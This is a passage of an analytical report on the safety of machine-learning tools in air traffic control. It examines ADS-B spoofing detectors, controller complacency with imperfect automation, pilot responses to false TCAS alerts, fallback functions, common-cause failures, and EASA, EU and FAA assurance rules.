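| Angle between real and reported paths | Detected within an hour | Median delay | Position error after that delay |
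|---|---|---|---|
| 1° | 65% | 41.6 minutes | 6 miles |
| 5° | 96% | 16.5 minutes | 12 miles |
| 20° | 99% | 8.1 minutes | 22 miles |
| 45° | 99.5% | 5.8 minutes | 36 miles |

The detection rates look good, but in every row the position error already exceeds the 5-mile separation minimum at the median alarm time. This makes the system more useful for finding interference than for keeping two aircraft apart. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that the delay in detection is a problem where people need to react quickly, and say that accepting some false alarms would shorten it.

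They report a false-alarm rate of 0%, but they set the alarm threshold at the lowest score among the same 1,000 genuine tracks, so no other result was possible. Even if a separate test of 1,000 genuine tracks produced no false alarms, the true rate could still be 0.3%. At that rate, Europe's roughly 35,000 daily flights would produce about 100 false alarms a day.

The system is also designed to distinguish deceived aircraft from invented ones. Half an hour into a simulated attack with an angle of 20°, it correctly identified 78.5% of deceived aircraft, but classed 13.9% as normal and 7.6% as invented. Classing a real aircraft as invented may be the more dangerous mistake, because a controller might stop keeping other traffic away from it. The check needs at least three trustworthy receivers, and only 63% of Europe's area had three or more receivers, trustworthy or not.

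Other detectors use only the data in the messages. In *A Machine Learning Approach for the Detection of Injection Attacks*, Price, Slimane and colleagues (2023) used one hour of traffic within 50 kilometres of New York's John F. Kennedy airport. They combined 7,978 genuine samples with 9,612 scripted ones that showed changed paths, drifting speeds or invented aircraft. Their best model classified 99.05% of all samples correctly, a measure they call the "detection rate" but most researchers call accuracy. Its false-alarm rate was 0.76% and its missed-attack rate was 1.10%.

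The false-alarm rate is less impressive in a busy sector, where twenty aircraft each sending two position reports a second would produce about 18 false alarms a minute. The invented aircraft may also have been easy to spot, because the script drew their speeds at random from between 1 metre per second, which is walking pace, and 300. Price and colleagues calculated two of the inputs, signal strength and the frequency shift caused by motion, instead of measuring them, and a real attacker's transmitter might produce quite different values.

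Ahmed et al. (2025), in *Automatic dependent surveillance-broadcast (ADS-B) anomalous messages and attack type detection*, compared three models on nine types of attack. The best, DeepGBM, was 98% accurate. It found essentially all invented aircraft but did badly on delayed messages, with a recall of 34% in the results table and 50% in the text. Delayed messages were rare in the test, so they barely affected overall accuracy.

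A more serious weakness is that Ahmed et al. took all 180,716 normal messages from OpenSky and generated all 163,490 malicious ones in a simulator. A model could therefore score well by learning to recognise the simulator, for example from the way it rounds numbers, without learning anything about attacks. The results don't show whether this happened. A fairer test would include normal traffic from the same simulator.

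Ngamboé, Marrocco and colleagues (2025), in *New Machine Learning Approaches for Intrusion Detection in ADS-B*, focused on gradual attacks, which earlier detectors had struggled to catch. They trained two models on normal OpenSky traffic and then on labelled examples of tampering. The better model had an F1 score of 98.9%, compared with 94.3% for the other. But it took 7.26 seconds to give an answer, compared with 2.1 seconds. An aircraft at 480 knots flies almost a nautical mile in 7.26 seconds.

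A detector's headline figure can also leave out most of its mistakes. Quek, Hua and Lin (2025), in *Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast Preamble Classification for Spoofing Detection*, tried to recognise individual transponders from small differences in their signals. Their recommended model has an average precision of 97% but an accuracy of only 64%. It is nearly always correct when it accepts a signal as coming from the right aircraft, but about a third of all the signals tested were genuine ones that it wrongly rejected. The test used only 255 live signals from 12 sources, so it mainly measured whether the model could distinguish one transponder from another.

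### Attacks that nobody simulated

Cretin and colleagues noted in 2020 that there was no public record of real false-data attacks on air traffic control, so researchers had to create their own examples. When the same script produces the training and test attacks, a high score shows that the detector recognises that script's attacks. It is much weaker evidence that the detector would catch a different kind of attack, as the Oslo–Paris flight showed.

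Ngamboé and colleagues report that their better model also worked on attacks that were not in its training data. This is a more useful test, but the same team simulated those attacks too. In a stronger test, a separate team would design the attacks without knowing how the detector works, and results would be reported for each type of attack.

Real examples of satellite spoofing exist. *Track-Consistency-Based GNSS RFI Monitoring Using Crowdsourced ADS-B Sensor Networks* (2026) presents a way to find sudden position inconsistencies in public ADS-B data that could be caused by interference. Researchers could use these events to test their detectors on false positions recorded in real traffic. But because the method finds sudden changes, the test would probably include few of the slow drifts that are hardest to detect. It would also be of little use for measuring how well detectors identify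 invented aircraft.

### Detectors that can themselves be misled

An attack detector is also a machine learning model, so adversarial inputs can fool it. Experiments in 2024 showed that small, calculated changes to ADS-B data could mislead several common types of anomaly detector, including those trained only on normal traffic. Changes calculated for one detector also reduced the accuracy of others, so keeping a detector's design secret offers limited protection. Training detectors on altered data helps, but attackers can develop new kinds of alterations.

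Someone could also tamper with the training data. Ahmed et al. describe a 2024 study in which Luo and colleagues degraded anomaly detectors by adding false samples that were hard to notice. Ahmed et al. criticise the study for focusing on whether the attack was feasible and offering no practical defence. A provider can reduce this risk by controlling who can add data to its archive, but that does not address false positions that real aircraft have already broadcast.

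### False traffic in the archives

A model can learn from false traffic data even if nobody is trying to attack it. Public archives store what aircraft report, and spoofed aircraft report false positions. A model trained on ADS-B data from northern Europe in April 2025, when interference affected more than a quarter of flights, would probably have learned from some false positions.

Random errors tend to average out in training, but spoofing can repeat the same error. If dozens of spoofed flights appear to visit the same place, their tracks can look like a popular route. A trajectory predictor trained on them might give some probability to a turn that no aircraft ever made.

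Spoofed tracks can also make a model's uncertainty estimates too large. Suppose ordinary flights vary by 0.5 miles around a predicted path, and 2% of the archived tracks have false positions 10 miles to either side. The standard deviation in the data rises from 0.5 to 1.5 miles. A conflict detector that uses the larger value would raise more false alerts, even for aircraft with accurate position reports.

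An attack detector can become less sensitive if the data used to set its threshold contains attacks. Jansen and colleagues treated their OpenSky data as normal traffic but acknowledge that they couldn't rule out errors or attacks, although they examined that day's data and found none. Their threshold depends on the lowest score among 1,000 supposedly normal tracks. If one of those tracks had been spoofed, the threshold could have dropped far enough to accept similar attacks, and the reported false-alarm rate would still have been 0%. If 1 in 1,000 archived tracks were spoofed, a random sample of 1,000 would have a 63% chance of including at least one.

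Deleting tracks with sudden jumps would remove the most obvious errors, but it would leave slow drifts and might remove real flights with gaps in their data. A provider that stores radar and ADS-B positions separately can compare them before training. If it kept only the merged tracks, it may no longer be able to tell which positions were false. Published measurements of how much spoofed records change a trained model are hard to find.

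### From a false position to a controller's decision

Studies that follow false sensor data through a learned tool to a controller's decision are also hard to find. The simulation by Zongo and colleagues comes closest, because it follows false positions through a learned policy to the resulting separation between drones. But the drones act on their own, so there is no controller who might notice the error or make it worse. The studies of ADS-B detectors generally stop at whether the system raises an alarm.

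*GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment* (2025) examines how pilots respond to three simulated spoofing scenarios. It calls the lack of research on human responses a significant gap. Pilots have instruments and tasks that controllers don't, so their responses don't show how controllers would respond.

Multiplying the results of separate studies wouldn't give a reliable estimate either. Suppose a detector misses 10% of false positions, and controllers, tested separately, also miss 10%. If the misses were independent, only 1% would get past both. But a slow drift that looks normal to the detector will probably look normal to the controller too. If both tend to miss the same cases, the true figure could be close to 10%.

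## Controllers, collision alerts and fallback when a failure goes unreported

If a false position gets past the detectors and a learned tool acts on it, a controller may be the next person able to stop the error. The controller can fail to notice that the tool's advice is wrong even when the tool only advises and a person decides, which is how providers often describe such tools and how the FAA describes SMART.

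Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish handover, in which a person takes over when a system fails or reaches its limits, from error detection, in which a person has to recognise a bad output and decide whether to override it. Error detection works only if the error is detectable, the person is able to detect it, and the person has an effective way to intervene. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of human control when people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

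A controller can compare a bad heading suggestion with the traffic on the display, but a missed conflict leaves nothing to compare.

There is a good case for relying on people, because research cited in *Guidelines on Decision Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (Beller, Humm and colleagues, 2022) found them better than machines at handling situations nobody predicted. The paper's own example is the go-around, in which a pilot abandons a landing and climbs away. This happens in about 3 of every 1,000 approaches in Europe. Controllers learn to handle it in initial training, although it gets complicated if another aircraft has just taken off towards the same airspace. The pilot reports a go-around, and the controller can see the aircraft climb. The example therefore shows that controllers recover well from events they know about, but it is weaker evidence that they would notice a silent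 failure.

### Controllers with an imperfect conflict aid

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced, fully qualified controllers with an aid for detecting conflicts. The simulation used "free flight", a concept in which pilots share decisions that controllers normally make. In the first experiment, a reliable aid improved the controllers' performance and reduced their workload. In the second, the aid was inaccurate, and controllers detected a particular conflict better without it.

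The two results are compatible, because an aid can reduce the total number of missed conflicts while making controllers worse at finding the ones it misses. Suppose a controller working alone finds 95% of conflicts and so misses 50 in 1,000. With an aid, the controller acts on every alert but pays less attention to the rest of the traffic, and finds only half of the conflicts the aid misses.

| Conflicts the aid finds | Missed by the aid, per 1,000 | Missed by both if the controller still finds 95% | Missed by both if the controller finds half |
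|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 20 | 1 | 10 |
| 90% | 100 | 5 | 50 |
| 80% | 200 | 10 | 100 |

An aid that finds 98% of conflicts is worth having even with a less attentive controller. At 90% it makes no difference, and at 80% the controller and the aid together miss twice as many conflicts as the controller would alone. A tool that found 98% of conflicts in testing could drop to 80% on unfamiliar traffic, and the controller would have no particular reason to pay more attention.

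*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) reports a more recent experiment that measured how quickly people respond. Each of 204 students managed a simulated sector with about eight aircraft at a time. For half of the students, the software highlighted every pair of aircraft at the same level on converging paths, and the student judged whether they would conflict. For the other half, the software resolved conflicts itself by moving one aircraft up 1,000 feet.

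Both versions handled 24 of 30 conflicts correctly and missed the same 6. These failures were silent because the screen still showed the automation as active. Students with the fully automatic version took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the missed conflicts. In that time, two aircraft flying head-on at 480 knots each close by 3.2 nautical miles. The groups did not differ significantly in the share of missed conflicts they resolved.

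Professional controllers might respond faster than the students did. But the software failed about once every 15 minutes, which gave the students good reason to keep checking. A controller whose tool fails once a year might take much longer to notice a failure.

Another simulation, with 192 participants, suggests that a second source of information helps. Participants who had both highlighting and automatic resolution noticed a failed resolution 23.6 seconds sooner than those who had only automatic resolution, provided the highlighting still worked.

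### Attention and lost practice

Researchers call it complacency when people rely on automation without checking it enough. It need not come from laziness, because checking a good tool usually wastes time. If an aid handles 999 of 1,000 conflicts correctly, a controller who rechecks all of them will find one error and have less time for other work.

Telling controllers to trust the tool less may not help. In the experiment by Griffiths and colleagues, students were more likely to resolve a missed conflict when their trust was above their own average. The researchers suggest that rising trust may mean a student has learned to predict what the automation will do. An earlier study by the same group found that rising trust slowed students down, but the new study did not reproduce this result.

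Workload had a clearer effect. For each point of workload above their own average, on a ten-point scale, students were 1.75 times less likely to resolve a missed conflict. The figure for fatigue was 1.40. Controllers may therefore be least able to catch a tool's errors when traffic is heavy, which is also when they need the tool most. Removing the tool has a downside too. In a simulation with eight retired controllers, heavier traffic significantly reduced conflict detection only when they had no automated help with routine tasks.

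Whether people notice a failure also depends on what kind it is. In a 1968 flight simulator experiment, pilots missed 39 of 216 failures (18%) in which the autopilot stopped controlling the aircraft, but only 5 of 216 in which it slowly steered the aircraft off course. A caution light reduced the number of misses. This is a good reason to use runtime monitors, provided they don't raise so many false alarms that controllers ignore them.

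Controllers who have relied on a tool for years may also get worse at working without it. In simulated air traffic control, people with better manual conflict-detection skills intervened faster and more accurately when automation failed, although much of the variation had other causes. The experiment doesn't show how fast a qualified controller's skills fade. A provider could find out by regularly testing controllers in a simulator without the tool and recording how many conflicts they find.

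### Eight controllers and six kinds of attack

Training might also help controllers recognise false data. Hagl, Boonsong and colleagues (2026), in *Fake Aircraft, Real Threats*, tested a half-day course on eight experienced Swedish controllers, none of whom had trained for cyberattacks before. The simulator had six types of attack:

- an aircraft ignored instructions;
- an aircraft intermittently sent a false altitude and speed;
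- an aircraft stood still for 3 to 15 seconds;
- an aircraft sent an invalid or emergency transponder code;
- an aircraft changed heading without an instruction;
- a copy of a real aircraft appeared with the same identity.

The controllers practised with the simulator for 25 minutes, had a short briefing on the attacks, and did a second 25-minute run. They then watched an animated video showing what the attacks look like and did a third run. Only the last two runs counted. The average score rose from −390.90 in the second run to −198.53 in the third, and seven of the eight controllers improved.

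Scores could be negative because a controller lost 100 points for a wrong answer or for not answering within eight minutes. Naming an attack within a minute earned 100 points, and naming it later earned fewer. The researchers then multiplied the rewards for each type of attack by 1 − d and the penalties by d, where d was the share of such attacks that controllers had identified, and divided the total by the number of attacks.

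This weighting makes it almost impossible to get a positive average. Suppose the controllers identify 80% of one type of attack immediately and miss the rest. They earn an average of 0.8 × 100 × 0.2 = 16 points per attack and lose 0.2 × 100 × 0.8 = 16, so the total is zero. Any slow answer makes the total negative. A negative average is therefore a poor measure of how well the controllers did.

The size of the scores is more worrying. One penalty can't exceed 100 points, so an average of −390.90 per attack implies about four or more penalties for every real attack. The most likely explanation is that controllers made many wrong guesses, although Hagl and colleagues don't report how many. They do warn that treating a real aircraft as false is dangerous. The controllers also weren't very confident that they had identified the malicious aircraft. Their average rating, on a scale from 0 to 4,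 was 1.0 in the second run and 1.88 in the third, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Hagl and colleagues attribute the better scores to repeated practice, the video, or both. No group practised without watching the video, so the study can't separate the two effects. Chance also determined which attacks occurred, so the third run may have been easier for some controllers. The scores didn't cover the controllers' ordinary work, so it isn't clear whether looking for attacks made them worse at separating traffic.

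The setting was also unrealistic. Controllers typed their instructions instead of speaking, and handled traffic at Venice rather than in their own sectors. One said that the equipment at work could help distinguish a pilot's error from an attack. Each aircraft had a 30% or 40% chance of being part of an attack. Another participant said that such situations almost never happen at work, which makes it hard to stay alert for them. All six attacks produced something odd on the screen. None was a slow drift that matched the flight plan, so the results don't show whether training would help with that hardest case.

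### What pilots do with false warnings

Pilots are another safeguard, but they depend on instruments that can also receive false signals. In *A View from the Cockpit*, Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues (2020) asked 30 pilots qualified on the Airbus A320 to fly a simulator during three kinds of attack. In one, the Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) warned of aircraft that didn't exist. In another, the ground-proximity system issued a "pull up" warning shortly before landing. In the third, a false glideslope, the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway, led pilots along a path 107 metres too high.

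| False signal | First response | Later response | Pilots who felt the aircraft was less safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS alerts | All but one followed the instructions while the full alerts were on | 15 ended the flight with traffic warnings but no instructions, and 11 with TCAS off | 28 of 30 |
| Ground-proximity alarm | 20 abandoned the landing and 10 landed | 11 of the 20 switched the system off before the next attempt | 14 of 30 |
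| Glideslope | 26 abandoned the landing and 4 landed | 23 of the 26 landed on the second attempt, many with another landing aid | 19 of 30 |

Pilots followed an average of 4.5 false TCAS instructions before turning the instructions off. One compared the effect to "crying wolf". Those who did so were mostly right that the alerts were false, but they also lost the system's protection against real aircraft. Some had noticed that the controller couldn't see the supposed intruders, so asking the controller by radio can help expose a false alert.

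The glideslope attack set off no alarm, and at first everything seemed normal. Pilots identified it faster than they identified the TCAS attack, but on average they began to climb away only at 930 feet, a little over a minute before they would have landed. Many realised what was wrong only when they could see the runway's guidance lights, which show whether an aircraft is too high or too low. In thick cloud they would have seen the lights later or not at all.

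None of the pilots had a major incident, which is encouraging, but they knew the study was about cyberattacks. They also flew alone on a desktop simulator and faced the attacks in the same order, so the first attack may have made them more suspicious of the others. A real crew has a second pilot who could notice the problem, but neither pilot would be expecting an attack.

### Two alerts before a collision

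If neither the controller nor the learned tool detects a conflict, two safety nets remain. The first is a ground-based conflict alert, which usually projects each aircraft's current track a minute or two ahead and raises an alarm if two aircraft would come too close. It follows fixed rules, so it doesn't make a learned detector's mistakes on unfamiliar traffic. But it usually gets its positions from the same merged tracks as the learned tool, so if a false position makes a 4-mile gap look like 7 miles, both use the wrong distance.

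The second safety net is TCAS, which works without the controller. It sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft and calculates their distance from the delay of the replies. The replies also contain altitude measured from air pressure, so a false GNSS position has little effect on the basic calculation. According to Smith and colleagues, aircraft with more than 30 seats have had to carry TCAS since 1993.

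TCAS first gives a traffic advisory, which points out the other aircraft. If the two get closer, it gives a resolution advisory, such as an instruction to climb or descend. The systems in the two aircraft coordinate so that they don't send both crews in the same direction. Pilots have to respond within seconds, and the protection depends on their doing so, as the Überlingen collision showed.

The table compares what each protection uses. The last two columns are inferred from how the systems work and assume that no primary radar fills the gap.

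| Protection | Main data | If an aircraft reports a false GNSS position | If its transponder is silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned conflict detector | Merged tracks and flight plans | May miss a conflict | Has no current track |
| Ground conflict alert | Merged tracks | May miss a conflict | Has no current track |
| TCAS | Transponder replies | Mostly unaffected | Can't detect the aircraft |

Transponder failures have caused dangerous situations. Smith and colleagues describe a Delta Air Lines flight that took off in March 2011 with its transponder inactive. Nobody noticed for ten minutes, and in that time the plane came close to three other aircraft. They also attribute a fatal 2006 collision over Brazil partly to a failed transponder that did not relay collision-avoidance messages.

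Even when TCAS works, it doesn't restore a separation minimum. Two aircraft flying in parallel 4 miles apart have lost the required 5 miles, but they aren't about to collide, so TCAS correctly issues no alert. It also stops giving resolution advisories below about 1,000 feet, which an aircraft on a normal approach reaches about 3 miles from the runway. If an arrival-spacing tool leaves 2.5 miles between two aircraft instead of 3, TCAS may therefore give no instruction, even if the second aircraft flies into the first one's wake.

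### False collision alerts near Washington

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines flight collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. About a month later, crews of commercial flights and Coast Guard aircraft near the same airport began to receive TCAS alerts about aircraft that weren't there. Two members of the U.S. House of Representatives reported in a letter (2025) that there were ten resolution advisories and three go-arounds in the first week of March.

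Interference from a US government counter-drone system caused the alerts. According to the letter, the FAA analysed the radio spectrum and traced them to Secret Service equipment at a nearby military site. The FAA had approved the equipment for a particular frequency range, with filters to protect neighbouring bands, but found that the Secret Service had operated it outside the agreed limits and without notifying the FAA.

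At a Senate hearing, Senator Ted Cruz said that the Navy and the Secret Service had been testing counter-drone technology, that the Navy had used the same band as TCAS, and that the FAA had warned both against using it. Chris Rocheleau, the acting head of the FAA, confirmed this account, according to FlightGlobal. Fortune (2025) reports that Cruz described the alerts as inadvertent.

It is less clear exactly who was responsible. Flying's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts* reports the agency's denial while an investigation was still under way. In February 2026, Shepardson's *US government counter-drone testing disrupted DC flights in 2025* still attributed the alerts to testing by the Secret Service and the Navy, citing the FAA and Cruz. The technical cause therefore seems well established, though the agencies' accounts differ.

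These alerts occurred without anyone deliberately imitating an aircraft. The crews could not quickly tell from the alert alone that it was false, and ignoring a real one could have been fatal. A few false alerts probably won't persuade pilots to switch TCAS off, but if false alerts continued for weeks at one airport, crews might start to doubt the next real one, as the pilots in the simulator did.

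### A simpler function that takes over

A provider can also prepare for failures before the safety nets are needed. If a runtime monitor rejects the learned component's answer, the system can switch to a simpler function that engineers have verified. In symbols, the system uses

y = f(x) if the monitor accepts the answer, and y = g(x) if it doesn't,

where f is the learned component and g the simpler function. For arrival spacing, g could be the kind of conservative rule that De Petris and colleagues use, with larger buffers. For conflict detection, it could project each track in a straight line and add a generous margin.

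The simpler function usually gives up some capacity in exchange for being easier to check. But verification shows only that it does what its designers specified. If it uses the same false position as the learned component, it will calculate the wrong gap between aircraft even though it is working as specified.

It also can't help when the monitor accepts a wrong answer. The overall error rate is

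P(error) = P(f wrong and accepted) + P(rejected) × P(g wrong | rejected).

In the landing-camera test by Dario and colleagues, the three monitors together accepted wrong answers on 10.5% of images and rejected 40.8% of all images. If a simpler function had handled the rejected images and been wrong on 5% of them, the overall error rate would have been 12.5% (10.5% + 2.0%), compared with 20.2% for the network alone. But most of the remaining errors would have been wrong answers the monitors accepted, and the simpler function would have handled about two fifths of the images.

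The switch also has to happen early enough to widen the gap between aircraft. For example, the learned tool might have spaced two arrivals 3.8 miles apart when the simpler rule requires 4.5. If the leader flies at 160 knots and the follower slows to 140, adding the extra 0.7 miles takes 2.1 minutes, and the leader covers 5.6 miles in that time. If the leader is due to slow down 4 miles from the runway, the switch must happen while the leader is at least about 10 miles from the runway. After that, the controller may have to send the follower around for another approach.

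### When two protections share a cause

Adding protections makes a system look very safe on paper. Suppose the learned conflict detector and the ground conflict alert each fail at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, or once in 10,000 hours. If their failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸.

Now suppose that 5% of each one's failures have a cause that defeats both, such as a false position in the merged track. The rate becomes

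0.05 × 10⁻⁴ + (0.95 × 10⁻⁴)² ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour,

which is about 500 times higher. For a provider with 100 sectors open around the clock, a double failure would happen about once every 83 days instead of once in 114 years. The 5% is only an assumption, but the independent part of the calculation contributes almost nothing once there is any substantial shared cause.

A third protection helps only if it avoids the shared cause. If it also fails at 10⁻⁴ per hour but uses the same merged track, the rate at which all three fail stays close to 5 × 10⁻⁶. If it is fully independent, the rate falls to about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Making the software more reliable doesn't help much when the shared cause is external, because fixing programming errors doesn't reduce the number of spoofed aircraft.

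GNSS errors can make several functions fail together. A false position can affect the learned detector, the ground alert and the simpler function because all three use the same track. False GNSS time can disturb multilateration and some radars, which the provider may be relying on to check that position. In areas with frequent interference, the shared fraction could be well above 5%. A radar with its own time source is valuable, even if it is less precise than ADS-B, because it does not depend on GNSS.

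TCAS is mostly independent of GNSS, but it can fail from the same causes as secondary radar and ADS-B. All three use the same radio frequencies and normally depend on the aircraft's transponder. Interference on those frequencies could trigger false alerts in the cockpit and degrade the controller's picture at the same time. In their letter about the Washington alerts, the members of the U.S. House of Representatives asked whether there had also been interference in other bands.

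The figure of 10⁻⁸ assumes that someone notices and repairs each failure within about an hour. If each failure instead goes unnoticed for a month, each protection is out of service about 7% of the time. Even if the failures are independent, both protections are out together about 0.5% of the time, or nearly two days a year. Testing a backup regularly can therefore matter as much as making it independent.

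### Working without the tool

Controllers who stop trusting a tool usually accept less traffic and leave more space between aircraft. If arrivals fly at 140 knots, a runway can take about 47 an hour with 3-mile gaps and 28 with 5-mile gaps. In the first hour after the change, 19 aircraft that were due to land would have to wait, divert or stay on the ground at their departure airports.

If controllers lose surveillance altogether, they can fall back on procedural control, in which pilots report their positions and controllers separate aircraft by time or altitude. A common minimum for two aircraft on the same route and level is ten minutes. At 480 knots that is 80 nautical miles, 16 times the usual radar minimum. The method is safe with little traffic, but controllers could not suddenly switch to it in a crowded sector designed for radar.

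Flow managers can reduce future traffic by delaying departures, but they can't do much about aircraft already in the air. Suppose a sector accepts 50 flights an hour with a learned tool and 35 without it. If the tool fails and most of the next hour's flights have already taken off, up to 15 more may arrive than the controllers can handle comfortably. Neighbouring sectors can hold some of them if they have room. A provider that uses a tool to raise capacity should therefore check that controllers can cope with the higher traffic without the tool until that traffic can be reduced.

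The controller also needs time to understand the situation. Checking 20 aircraft for five seconds each takes 100 seconds, during which an aircraft at 480 knots flies about 13 nautical miles. A controller who has been separating the traffic may need much less time than one who has mostly watched software do it. A second controller, if one is available, can help by coordinating with neighbouring sectors.

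Fallback kept traffic safe in the 2023 NATS shutdown, but an alarm had alerted staff to the failure. When a failure is silent, fallback starts only once someone suspects it, and a controller may hesitate to cut a runway's capacity by 40% on the basis of one odd prediction.

It would help if controllers could stop using a learned tool without first proving it wrong. Providers also need people who look for problems across many flights. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight, in which people such as developers monitor a system over days or weeks and redesign or retrain it if necessary. One controller is unlikely to notice that a model has started predicting landing speeds 12 knots too high, but an engineer who reviews each day's landings could notice and switch the airport to wider spacing before the next busy period.

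## What testing and regulation can show before deployment

Before a model enters service, there are no live predictions to review, so the provider and its regulator have to judge it from its documents and tests. Most methods for judging aviation software were designed for programs that follow written rules.

### Why reading the code is not enough

In conventional software assurance, engineers write down what a program must do and trace each requirement to the lines of code that carry it out. They run tests until every line has run, and reviewers look for lines that match no requirement. The checks are stricter where a fault could do more harm. These methods are suited to finding faults like the check missing from NATS's rewritten flight-planning software, which someone could have found by comparing the old and new versions.

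The code of a neural network mostly multiplies inputs by weights and adds up the results. If a network with 50,000 weights predicts landing speeds, a handful of test landings will run every line of its code, so test coverage can reach 100% before anyone has tried a strong headwind. If its predictions are off by 12 knots for nearly empty A320s, no single line contains the mistake, and no requirement corresponds to any one weight. Retraining can also change all 50,000 weights at once, whereas an engineer who edits one line of ordinary code can usually work out which functions it affects.

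Reviewers still need to check that the code does its arithmetic correctly. But the system learns its behaviour from data on past landings, so they also have to examine those data and how the developers used them. Some companies avoid this problem by using knowledge-based AI, which draws its conclusions from explicit rules and facts. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) notes that aviation's safety standards are pushing some applicants back towards this approach.

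### Learning assurance for a landing-speed model

EASA's alternative is learning assurance, the process of collecting evidence at each stage of a model's development that the developers have found and corrected errors and that the model will work on new inputs. EASA calls it one of the foundations of its current guidance, the concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. A model that predicts landing speeds for arrival spacing can illustrate the steps.

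The developers first define the operational design domain. It might cover one airport, a list of aircraft types, the current approach procedure and headwinds up to 40 knots. "Normal operations" would be too vague, because nobody could tell whether it included a nearly empty A320. The developers also state how well the model must perform within the domain, for example that its error may exceed 10 knots on no more than 1% of landings.

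The developers then show that the data cover this domain. By counting the landings in each wind band, they would find a band with only eleven landings. They could collect more data for that band, or limit the model to lighter winds and use a conservative rule in stronger ones, as in the SESAR framework. They also check for wrong labels and missing values, and set aside test landings from different months.

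During training, developers record the data, the settings and the random starting values so that another team can reproduce the model. They freeze the weights when training ends, because a model that kept learning in service would soon differ from the version they tested.

Developers begin verification by testing the model on landings they set aside for this purpose, with separate results for each aircraft type, runway and wind band. They then repeat the tests on the control room's computers, because engineers often convert a model to a more compact number format, which can slightly change its outputs. If the converted model can express speeds between 100 and 180 knots in only 256 steps, each step is about 0.3 knots, which is harmless. Small changes matter more in a conflict detector that alerts when the estimated probability of a conflict reaches 50%, since a drop from 50.1% to 49.9% removes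 the alert.

Robustness tests measure how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. A predicted speed that moves by 15 knots when the wind changes by one knot is suspicious. Developers should also test the model with missing fields, wrong units and adversarial inputs.

Once the model is in service, the provider compares its predictions with the speeds that radar measures and watches for inputs outside the domain. A retrained version goes through the same steps.

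Much depends on how carefully people follow these steps. The researchers who built the Zurich conflict detector followed an EASA method and still had a flawed data split and negative distances. A regulator can use the steps to find such weaknesses, but still has to decide how many landings in a strong wind are enough.

### What is binding and what is still a proposal

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act sets requirements for high-risk systems. In a roadmap written while the Act was still a proposal, EASA expected these requirements to apply to air traffic services indirectly, through future aviation rules that take account of them. According to EASA, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 responds to these requirements with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI.

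EASA published the proposal on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). Unmanned Airspace reports that it covers AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works with them in a team (Level 2). EASA's description of Level 2 includes making decisions automatically under human oversight. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes the requirements as not tied to any particular technology, with an emphasis on transparency, human oversight and safety throughout a system's life.

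The table shows how the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which the proposal is meant to extend to aviation, relate to three of the problems in air traffic services.

| Problem | What the Act requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar inputs | Data that represent the intended use and setting; suitable accuracy and robustness | How many examples of each condition are enough |
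| False data | Protection against tampered training data and inputs designed to mislead a model | What to do about false positions from signals that nobody aimed at the model |
| Unflagged errors | Automatic logs, stated accuracy, and people who can detect anomalies and override the system | How anyone detects an error that looks normal |

The last row is the weakest, because investigators can use a log to reconstruct a silent failure only after something has made them suspect one. Human oversight has the same limitation.

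A proposal creates no legal duties. Even after EASA adopts one, providers may propose other ways to meet a rule than its "acceptable means of compliance". EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to add the general framework to the rules for each part of aviation. *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the plan for this work, lists the regulations EASA intends to amend, including those on air traffic providers, controllers' licences, ground equipment and information security.

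Some of those regulations already bind providers whether or not they use machine learning. A European provider must assess the safety of a change to its system before putting the change into service, and manage information-security risks that could affect safety. EASA can also make its guidance binding on one applicant at a time. EASA reports in its roadmap that it has applied its first concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, extra requirements that a regulator writes for a novel design.

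The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International have been drafting a joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983, for developing and approving aviation products that contain AI. It should give engineers more detail on how to build and check a model than a regulation can. Companies have to follow it only if a regulator or a contract requires it.

The FAA published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024. It favours introducing AI gradually and distinguishes models that are frozen before use from models that keep learning. It is a plan, not a regulation, and it mainly concerns aircraft.

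The FAA's own ground systems are subject to other requirements. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026), members of Congress cite a White House budget office memorandum that classes AI in "traffic control systems" as high-impact. Agencies must test such AI before deployment, get an independent review of its impact assessment, and train its operators. An agency can decide in writing that a system isn't high-impact, so these requirements may not apply to a tool that only plans traffic if the agency doesn't count it as part of a traffic control system.

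### Thirty million hours without a failure

Suppose a provider wants to show that a learned component fails dangerously less than 10⁻⁷ times per hour, or once in about 1,140 years of continuous use. If failures occur at random at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). The highest rate that a failure-free test leaves plausible at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

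e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n.

For a rate of 10⁻⁷, n is 30 million hours. The table shows how long the 22 US en-route centres would take to collect enough failure-free hours if they all ran the component continuously.

| Rate to demonstrate, per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time with 22 centres |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 6 days |
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 57 days |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 1.6 years |
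| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 16 years |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 156 years |

If one failure occurs during the test, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 and the time in the last row rises to about 246 years. A provider that retrains its model every year would have to restart the count each time. Even with 22 centres and no failures, it could not use this method to show a failure rate below about 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour for any one version.

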